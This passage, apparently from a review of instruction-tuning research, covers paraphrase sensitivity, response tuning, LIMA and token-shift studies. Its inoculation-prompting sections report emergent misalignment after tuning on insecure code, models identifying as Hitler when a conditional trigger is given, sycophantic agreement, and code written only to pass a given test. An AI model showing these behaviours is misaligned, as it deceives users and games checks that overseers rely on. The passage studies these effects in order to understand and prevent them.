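Developers who tune a model for one job often use a single instruction throughout. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how this affects the model's performance when the same request is worded differently. The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that were already instruction-tuned. Choi trained each model to label passages "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and the same instruction every time, then tested it with ten paraphrases of the instruction that were not in the training data.

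With each paraphrase, the model ranked 100 passages per query by how much more probable it made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score for a ranking runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top. The model never had to write a label, so failures to produce a permitted one couldn't lower its score. Choi defines sensitivity as the standard deviation of the score across the ten paraphrases:

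S = standard deviation of score(I₁), score(I₂), ..., score(I₁₀)

A model that does equally well with every paraphrase has a sensitivity of zero. Choi trained separate copies of each model with a short instruction and with a longer one that defined relevance strictly.

| Model | S before tuning | S after tuning, short instruction | S after tuning, detailed instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
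| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity to paraphrasing fell by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models. Before tuning, the smallest had scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. At 8B, neither training instruction changed sensitivity by a statistically reliable amount, but the difference between the two instructions was reliable. The average ranking improved in every case.

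Lower sensitivity could mean that a model understands instructions better and treats the ten paraphrases as equivalent. It could also mean that the model has stopped using the instruction and judges relevance whenever it gets a query and a passage. Scores would be steady in either case, because all ten paraphrases describe the task the model was trained on. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an instruction-conflict test, such as telling the model to label a passage "Irrelevant" when it answers the query.

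The 8B model, at least, still responded to the wording. After training with the detailed instruction, its score fell from 0.702 to 0.690 with a very short paraphrase, which only asked whether the passage answered the query, and rose from 0.719 to 0.745 with a longer one. A model that ignored instructions would have done equally well with both. But this sensitivity isn't a sign of understanding either, since the two paraphrases mean the same thing. Choi says the results don't identify the mechanism.

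Small changes in sensitivity can also depend on how researchers collect the answers. On a product-search task, the 8B model seemed more sensitive after tuning when Choi used its written answers. The increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, even though 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels.

### Rules that a model can't guess

A model can often infer the task from a query and a passage, or from a paragraph and a jumbled request to shorten it. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses a task without such clues. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, which the model must apply to the first match in the input. With the rule "ab → q", for example, "cabdab" becomes "cqdab". Nothing about "cabdab" suggests that rule, so a model can't succeed on new rules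 without using the instruction.

One study trained small models from scratch on a million examples of find-and-replace rules, then tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules. The total number of training examples stayed fixed, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, and the change came abruptly at around 400. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports the same lower limit of 300 with the same design. Presumably, a model can memorise what to do for each rule when there are few, but when there are many it is easier to learn how to find and replace in general.

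In a second version of the task, some inputs didn't contain the string to replace, so the correct output was the unchanged input. Models trained on few rules got all of these cases right, but they also returned the input unchanged when a new rule did apply. This would be expected if the models had learned a proxy objective, such as applying memorised rules and copying every other input. That policy would fit the training data but fail whenever a new rule called for a replacement.

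The training rules also had to be of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with highly repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc". These models learned to apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on rules with less repetitive strings, however many rules were in the training data. Training on a mix of three kinds of regular pattern (repeated letters, repeated sequences and mirrored sequences) enabled models to apply the less repetitive rules too, provided the training data had more than 500 rules.

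The models in these experiments had no pretraining, so the thresholds are a poor guide to how many instructions a real tuning dataset needs. But Zhang and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet. When tuned on few instructions, it too was correct only in the cases that required no change.

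The models that Alajrami and colleagues tuned on damaged instructions had already learned a great deal about summaries and exam questions in pretraining, and the damaged instructions still contained most of the request. The string-rewriting models, by contrast, had only the rule to work from. An instruction's content should matter most when the model can't get the same information from the input, the worked examples or its pretraining.

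### Asking for an unwanted trait

The wording can also matter when the model could predict the response without it. In inoculation prompting, researchers add to the training data an instruction that asks for a trait they don't want the model to pick up. They then test the model without that instruction. Two groups developed the method separately in 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. In another run, they used the same problems and answers but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training conversation. When tested without that sentence, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often used capitals. When the sentence added during training asked for capitals instead,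 the model answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

They also tuned a model on equal amounts of Spanish and French answers. It answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French the rest. When they added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

This might work because of how the loss depends on probability. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 as the start of an answer to an English question. The loss on that word is about 4.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If a request for Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training does little to make the model use more Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure for a broad change.

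On this account, the meaning of the added instruction should matter, and they tested that with emergent misalignment. This is a side effect in which a model tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They tuned models on insecure code with four different instructions:

| Added instruction | Did it reduce emergent misalignment? |
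| --- | --- |
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant writes code that often has a subtle error | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, and users often ask for it | No |
| A meaningless string of symbols | No |

The second and third instructions have almost the same wording, apart from the part about errors. So the effect doesn't come merely from adding a sentence in training and removing it for the test.

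The wording can work even when the model has only recently learned what it means. Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob." They then tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers with that sentence in the prompt. The sentence worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, and they couldn't explain why.

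In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on meaning in a labelled task. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. In the best case, adding a training instruction that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy. An instruction that named food or shoe size instead was much less effective.

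They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted trait before tuning, and compared this with how well it prevented the trait afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies to Reddit posts, and 0.57 for both agreeing with users' wrong answers and writing code only to pass a given test. These correlations fit the explanation based on surprise, though only loosely in the last two cases.

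These experiments all kept the training responses the same and changed only the instructions, as did the work on damaged instructions. But misspelling a request for a summary doesn't change the task, while the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" provides a different explanation for the Spanish in the response. The tests also differ, since standard benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can do a task, while inoculation experiments measure which behaviours it carries over to prompts without the instruction.

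### How far the meaning goes

Small changes in wording can have large effects even when they hardly change the meaning. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In the experiments on insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. A model can evidently use part of an instruction's meaning and still be sensitive to its wording.

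Inoculation also doesn't remove the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models tuned on data that would normally lead them to identify as Hitler. The training instruction was to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. With no added instruction at test time, none identified as Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so 90% of the time, and slight paraphrases also produced high rates. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" from the instruction stopped the behaviour. Misaligned answers were harder to contain, at 2% with no added instruction but 13% with some other test prompts.

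*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought a suppressed behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculated training prompts. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording, or in meaning as a separate program measured it. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that the models had tied each behaviour to their own representation of the instruction, which may differ from how a person would understand it.

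Most of the inoculation experiments started with models that already followed instructions. They show that such a model uses the meaning of its training instructions, but not that instruction tuning taught it to do so. In one experiment, however, Wichers and colleagues started with a base model, Qwen-2-7B, and tuned it entirely on programs that passed one given test but failed others. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the tuned model wrote more correct programs, and fewer that passed the given test but failed others, than it did after ordinary tuning. Unrelated instructions, such as to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well.

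Before tuning, none of the requests had made this base model write that kind of program, probably because it didn't yet follow instructions. The requests may still have made such programs slightly more probable, or the model may have learned to connect the two during tuning. Either way, the content of the instructions affected what a base model learned from the same responses.

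## What do models learn when the instructions are left out or cover a single task?

The content of training instructions can change what a model learns, but a base model can also learn to answer requests from data that contains no instructions. Hewitt and colleagues showed this by training models on responses alone, which they call response tuning. They also tuned models on a single task, such as writing poems, and found that most of these models also answered other kinds of requests.

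### Training on responses alone

Response tuning uses the same loss as instruction tuning, but with an empty string in place of every instruction:

loss(θ) = (1/k) × Σᵢ −log p_θ(responseᵢ | empty string)

This loss depends only on how probable the model makes each response when there is no request, so it contains no information about which response belongs to which request. A model could reach a low loss by learning to ignore the user and write any text that sounds like an assistant, such as a paragraph about bees in reply to a request for a recipe. Hewitt expected response tuning to produce a nonsense model and ran the experiment only to confirm that the method didn't work.

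The team tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset, without their instructions. For comparison, they tuned other copies on the same responses with the instructions included. All the models then answered the requests in AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The models always wrote the most probable next token.

The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned Llama, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Including instructions in the training data made the responses somewhat better, but the models learned to answer requests without them.

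Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training data might still have taught the link between request and response. First, the text was marked with the words "user" and "assistant", which a base model may already understand. When they replaced these words with "A" and "B", the response-tuned Llama still won 41.8% of the time. Second, some responses restate the request before answering it. They used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, almost the same as before, although it varied more between training runs.

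### How a base model can prefer an answer it never gives

If response tuning can't teach the link between requests and responses, the base model presumably had it already. Hewitt and colleagues looked for that link with a test they call response ranking. They drew two instruction–response pairs at random and asked whether the model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the second instruction's response:

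p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

A base model can pass this test without being able to answer the request. Suppose the instruction is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", and the model assigns these invented probabilities to three ways of continuing:

| Continuation | Base model | After response tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another request, "Give me a recipe for cake" | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
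| The right response, a tiramisu recipe | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| A response to another instruction, about passwords | 0.00000000001 | 0.000001 |

The base model makes the recipe 100,000 times as probable as the advice about passwords, so it passes. But it makes continuing with another request 20,000 times as probable as the recipe, so in practice it would write neither response. If response tuning makes both responses 100,000 times more probable because both sound like an assistant, the recipe becomes the most probable of the three continuations, even though the training never connected the recipe with the original request.

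On pairs from the Alpaca training data, the base Llama ranked the right response higher 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned Llama did so 77.4% of the time. The base OLMo scored 74.5% and the tuned one 74.3%. A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%, so both base models already linked instructions to the right responses, and instruction tuning did not strengthen that link.

However, this is an easy test. Two instructions drawn at random are usually about different subjects, so a model can pass by matching topics, such as mascarpone with tiramisu. It doesn't have to distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for a history of the dessert. A harder test would compare several responses about tiramisu, only one of which follows the instruction.

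The scores may also be too low because the test compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fall with each added token. A long, correct response can therefore get a lower probability than a short, irrelevant one, even when the model connects the request with the right subject.

### Tuning on poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. To test whether that variety was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned each model on a single narrow task, with the inputs included.

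As with the film reviews, a model tuned only on poems could learn either to do what the user asks or to write a poem whatever the request. Asking it for something other than a poem shows which of the two it learned.

| Training data | Examples | Input | Llama win rate | OLMo win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0 | none | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code | 374 | a request for a short program | 16.9% | 10.4% |
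| Arithmetic | 1,000 | a word problem | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 571 | "Write a poem called" and a title | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for" and a dish | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 1,000 | the ratings of two players | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The win rates are again against the model that was instruction-tuned on LIMA. Every dataset except chess produced a model that answered general requests, though much less well than the response-tuned models did. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on recipes began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, but then listed states and the origins of their names. The answers weren't always true; one tuned model traced Kentucky's name to a "Col. James Kent".

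When a request closely resembled the training problems, the arithmetic model used their notation and layout. Most of its other responses were ordinary prose, except that they ended with four hash signs and a whole number, the format the training answers use for their result.

The chess model, by contrast, replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games start in few ways. If most training responses begin with "1. e4", a model can lower its loss quickly by making that opening very probable after any input. Once it has written the first move, it naturally continues with the rest of a game.

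The single-task results have another possible explanation. Four of the five datasets pair questions or requests with responses that fulfil them, while the chess dataset's inputs are ratings. Those four may have taught the models that the text after the assistant's marker should do what the user asked, with poems or sums as examples. These results are therefore weaker evidence than response tuning that a model can follow instructions without learning to do so from its tuning data, because response tuning shows the model no requests.

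A model tuned for one job may still behave like a general chatbot when users ask it for something else, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test it for safety as they would a general chatbot.

### Three rules written by hand

Since such different kinds of training had similar effects, Hewitt and colleagues suspected that a very simple change to a base model might be enough. They wrote one by hand in about 20 lines of Python and applied it to Llama-2-7B without any training.

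Their program gives each possible next token w a score, given the text so far, x. It converts the scores into probabilities, p_rules, by raising e to the power of each score and scaling the results to add up to 1. It then multiplies these by the base model's probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

A score of s multiplies a token's probability by e^s. A score of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, +1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and −4 cuts it to about 2% of its original value. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all tokens, then makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

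The scores come from three rules:

- The score of the end token rises steadily, by 15 points over the first 250 tokens of the response. After 50 tokens, this makes ending about 20 times as probable relative to other tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. The symbols that make up the prompt's markers get −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while line breaks, list symbols and the exclamation mark get +1.
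- Any token that the text has already used gets −1.5, which cuts its weight to 22%.

Suppose the base model gives the first token of a response a 0.60 probability of being an angle bracket (the start of another marker), 0.30 of being "I" and 0.10 of being "The". The rules multiply the bracket's probability by e^−4 and that of "I" by e^−5, leaving about 0.011 and 0.002, while "The" stays at 0.10. After the three are scaled to sum to 1, "The" has a probability of 0.88, so the model starts a sentence instead of copying the prompt's layout.

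With all three rules, Llama won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about the same as after tuning on arithmetic. Hewitt and colleagues then removed one rule at a time:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Base model, no rules | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule about ending | 10.4% |
| Without the rule about repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed scores | 16.3% |

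Hewitt explains that each rule corrects a fault in base models' responses. The models go on too long, and they tend to repeat the prompt's formatting or give stock replies such as "I don't know". When they start well, they often write one reasonable sentence and then several variations on it.

The rules contain nothing about recipes, states or any other subject, so the content of the answers must come from the base model. The rules do take some account of the request, because the published code applies the repetition rule to words in the instruction as well as the response, although the paper describes it as covering only the response. This probably helps by making the model less likely to repeat the request or write another one like it.

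The experiment shows that a simple change can make a base model answer requests, but not that tuning makes the same change. Hewitt thinks single-task tuning probably does not.

### Why the win rates are a low bar

The rule-based model won almost a quarter of its comparisons, but many of its answers were poor. Hewitt and colleagues published three answers that they had not selected for quality. A request to explain kickball got a good answer. The question about the names of US states got a passage about the country's size, population and first European settlers. A request for actors who started on Broadway got a list of shows and films. The last two responses are on the right subject and look like answers, but they don't do what the user asked.

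The base model's 2.4% win rate is easy to beat because the model mostly doesn't answer, and a judge will usually prefer any relevant text that comes to an end. Hewitt and colleagues set a modest standard, treating a win rate above 10% as typical of models that give reasonable responses.

The opponent was also weak, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, so even a 50% win rate would only mean matching a basic assistant. The 43% from response tuning is much more impressive than the 24% from the rules, but neither figure measures how closely a model follows the details of a request.

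### Human ratings and missed requirements

An, Kim and Kim tested response tuning with more demanding measures in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024, revised 2025). They developed the method at about the same time as Hewitt and colleagues and used newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2). They took responses from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly (a set of 15,000 instruction-response pairs written by people) and removed both the instruction and the user's marker.

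Three students rated the responses to 805 requests as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. For the untuned Llama, 94% were not acceptable. Response tuning on Alpaca, which leaves out the instructions, reduced this to 2%, compared with 1% for instruction tuning. Leaving out the instructions worsened the ratings more with the other two collections. With LIMA, 13% of responses were not acceptable after tuning without instructions and 7% after tuning with them. With Dolly, the figures were 13% and 3%.

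A stricter test, InFoBench, breaks each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. For the models tuned on Alpaca, the results were:

| Model | Untuned | Response tuning | Instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

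Response tuning achieved about 80% of the improvement that instruction tuning did for Llama, and about 90% for Gemma-2-9B. But the response-tuned Llama missed 31% of the requirements, about a third more than the 23% missed by the instruction-tuned version. The response-tuned Gemma-2-9B missed about a quarter more than its instruction-tuned version.

One instruction asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned Llama got both the placement and the punctuation right. An and colleagues conclude that training on paired examples makes a model more sensitive to what a prompt requires.

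They also tested whether a response-tuned model could tell which requests to refuse. They added refusals of dangerous requests to the training responses, again leaving out the requests themselves. The refusals usually gave a reason, such as that the assistant couldn't help with violence. After training on 500 refusals and 1,000 ordinary LIMA responses, Gemma-2-9B refused 72% of dangerous requests on average, compared with 80% when the training included the requests.

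One of the test sets pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that use similar words, such as a question about killing a computer process. On this set, the same response-tuned model refused 79% of the dangerous requests and 20% of the harmless ones. If it had ignored the requests, it would have refused both kinds equally often. If it had only matched words or subjects, it would have struggled to tell them apart. This result is therefore better evidence than response ranking that the base model had learned something about what requests mean.

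The result was less convincing in other models. Mistral-7B, tuned on Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, refused only 49% of dangerous requests, compared with 89% when the training also included the requests. Response tuning apparently teaches a model how to refuse, but its ability to tell which requests to refuse varies a lot with the base model and the other training data.

An and colleagues also found that a response-tuned model can learn from text that isn't a response to anything. They took 1,000 excerpts from news articles, had GPT-4o tidy them up and give them an assistant's friendly tone, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. GPT-4 rated the model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for a model trained on LIMA's responses.

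Style also affects the win rates. An and colleagues had another model rewrite the Dolly responses to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. A Llama tuned on the rewritten responses beat one tuned on the originals in 66% of comparisons, though neither saw any instructions in training. This margin is larger than the one Hewitt and colleagues found between instruction tuning and response tuning, where the instruction-tuned model won about 57% of the time. Rewriting the Alpaca responses made no difference, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the originals.

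### Instruction data in pretraining

Both teams conclude that models learn to connect instructions with responses during pretraining. An and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange could teach this. But if a base model's pretraining included instruction data, as with some Qwen models, response tuning might only bring back what the model had already learned from that data.

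*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found signs that this kind of practice had become common. Among 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. The newer models' lead disappeared after the researchers tuned every model on the same exam questions and maths problems.

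This suggests that the newer models were ahead mainly because they had already been trained on the kinds of task in the tests. Some developers, including those of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, said they put instruction data in pretraining. Other developers chose the pretraining mixture that gave the best benchmark scores, so a base model may have been trained on relevant examples even if nobody added instructions to its data.

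An and colleagues are more exposed to this problem than Hewitt and colleagues, because all their main models date from 2024. They argue that such data can't have mattered much, since the untuned models almost never gave acceptable answers. This argument isn't strong, because a base model may have trained on many instructions in one layout and still fail when instructions appear between unfamiliar markers.

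*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a base model trained this way. Its late pretraining data included FLAN and the instruction data for Tülu 3, with blank lines between the messages instead of special markers. In trials that kept the markers, the base model wrote them in its answers, and its measured score on GSM8K fell from 49 to 0. The plain layout avoided this. Instruction data combined with examples of step-by-step reasoning raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its maths score from 43.1 to 48.7.

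The better safeguard is to use a model whose developers added no instruction data to pretraining, such as OLMo-7B-Feb2024. Response tuning worked about as well on it as on Llama-2. An and colleagues also tried response tuning on an OLMo-7B model without such data. The resulting model had a win rate of 37% against its instruction-tuned counterpart and refused 68% of one set of dangerous requests, compared with the counterpart's 97%.

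These results make it unlikely that response tuning depends on hidden instruction tuning. They fit the view that models learn to connect requests with responses by training on ordinary web text. The evidence is good for common requests and weaker for detailed requirements, which the response-tuned models missed more often.

It is also unclear whether pretraining teaches a model to work out what a request asks for or only to recognise familiar kinds of request. The refusal results suggest that models make some use of a request's meaning, but a model could still have learned only which questions people usually refuse to answer.

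No published study seems to have replicated response tuning on base models from 2025 or 2026, and many of those models would be poor subjects because their pretraining data included instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining included 17 billion tokens from FLAN, an instruction-tuning dataset. Response tuning on such a model could not show what the model had learned from ordinary text.

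A related result on OLMo 2 suggests that later tuning is still needed when pretraining includes instruction data. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well base and tuned versions keep track of things in a story. Tuning raised scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points, but it didn't improve scores on an implicit measure of the same ability. On that measure, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

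One would expect this if tuning mainly helps a model express what it already knows. But the comparison doesn't isolate instruction tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 was trained with all the stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, so later training may account for some of the gain.

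## Why can a thousand examples, or a prompt, be enough?

If base models already connect requests with responses, a little tuning should be enough to make one answer users. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta proposed a more general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. Alignment here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A subdistribution of formats is roughly the part of everything a model could write that suits a reply to a user.

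They add a corollary, that "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a model. Together these make four claims, and different results would count against each:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge comes from pretraining | Tuning teaches a model facts that no prompt could get from the base model |
| Capabilities come from pretraining | Tuning lets a model solve problems that the base model can't solve with any prompt |
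| Alignment teaches format | Tuning changes which task a model does, as well as how its answer looks |
| A small set of examples is enough | Responses keep getting better as the training set grows |

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A few examples might be enough to teach a simple new skill, while an intricate format might take thousands. Pretraining could also supply the ability to follow instructions, in which case the hypothesis could be true of a model that has the intended objective.

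### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary by tuning LLaMA 65B on their 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. To keep the style of responses uniform, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person.

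They then asked crowd workers to compare the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Other model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

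The best-known result is that LIMA's responses were equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This figure combines 18% wins and 25% ties, and GPT-4 won three times as often as it lost. All the responses date from April 2023, so the comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because both models started from LLaMA 65B. Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples but lost twice as often as it won, though its examples came from another language model and may have been worse.

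Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's responses to 50 prompts. They judged half of the responses excellent and found that all but six met the prompt's requirements. However, 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example with a related format, such as giving advice or writing a letter. To test the model without such examples, they added 13 prompts to the remaining seven. Of these 20 responses, 45% were excellent and 20% failed, compared with 12% failures in the original 50. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real. The unfamiliar prompts included a request for a comedy routine about an electricity company in the style of George Carlin. The tuning data had no related example, but the model had probably seen similar text from the web during pretraining.

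### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the examples mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, produced a better model than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

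The grading scale weakens that last result. A response could only get a 6 if it used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six levels mentioned accuracy. A model that became more accurate with more examples could have kept the same grade. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model learns an assistant's style quickly, but provides little evidence on whether more data would improve its answers in other ways.

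The number of examples of a given kind did matter. LIMA's original training set had no conversations with more than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 such conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model much about how people talk, so most of its ability to hold a conversation probably came from the base model.

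Six other examples had a similar effect on requests for a particular structure. Before adding them, Zhou and colleagues asked the model for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, and it used a different structure. Afterwards it used the five parts, although no training example was a marketing plan. The small number of added examples fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. But if the first thousand examples had taught the model to follow any instruction, it shouldn't have needed six more to follow an explicit list of headings.

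### Comparing models token by token

Ratings are indirect evidence of what tuning changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models directly with the base models they came from. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a request, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model gets the request and everything the tuned model has written so far, and assigns probabilities to the next token.
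3. The researchers find where the tuned model's chosen token ranks in the base model's list.

A position is "unshifted" if its token is the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it is the second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and about 8% were shifted.

Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts usually did not shift. In a response about a dog breed, the base model's first choices already included the key answer, "Chihuahua", and the animal's weight and length. The models differed most at the start of a response. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and the knowledge comes from the base model.

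### Why the other tokens can matter

Hewitt and colleagues also cite the 77.7% figure. At every position, the base model's prediction is based on the tuned model's response up to that point, so the figure doesn't mean that a base model would write 77.7% of the same response by itself. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is a likely continuation even for a base model. Without those words, the base model might have written another question.

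Small differences also add up. If two models agreed at 77.7% of positions and each position were independent, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰). Positions aren't actually independent, but one early difference can still change the rest of a response.

An average over tokens gives every token the same weight, though some matter more than others. In "The review is negative", a base model might agree with the tuned model on every word except the last, which is the whole answer. A word that seems stylistic, such as "cannot", can also determine whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

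Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, tested what a few tokens can do. They let a large base model write, but whenever its most probable next token had a probability below 0.3 or 0.4, a small tuned model supplied the next word. The small model provided about 10% of the tokens. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge:

| Large base model | Base model alone | Small tuned model alone | Both together | Large tuned model |
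| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combined models did much better than the small ones alone, so the large base models must have contributed ability that the small models lacked. But the small models' words could affect the reasoning as well as the tone. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team, 26 got called back, and the task was to work out how many didn't. Llama-2-70B answered 21. When the small model contributed openings such as "So, let's", the large one worked through the steps and got the correct answer, 17. Some of the other gains may come from format, because the maths scores used the last number in a response, and a base model that keeps writing after its answer will often end on the wrong one.

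Studies of reasoning also show that tuning can greatly change a model's ability while leaving most of its token choices the same. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' method to supervised tuning on reasoning problems and reports 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the figures for chat. An unshifted share near 78% therefore can't show that tuning changed only style.

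In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team found even fewer changes after reinforcement learning on maths. In one model, training left the probabilities almost the same at more than 98% of token positions. Yet putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains in accuracy, and swapping a similar share the other way removed them. The choice of tokens matters as well as their number. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens, where it disagreed most with a reasoning model, worked better than replacing 25% at random.

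### A prompt in place of tuning

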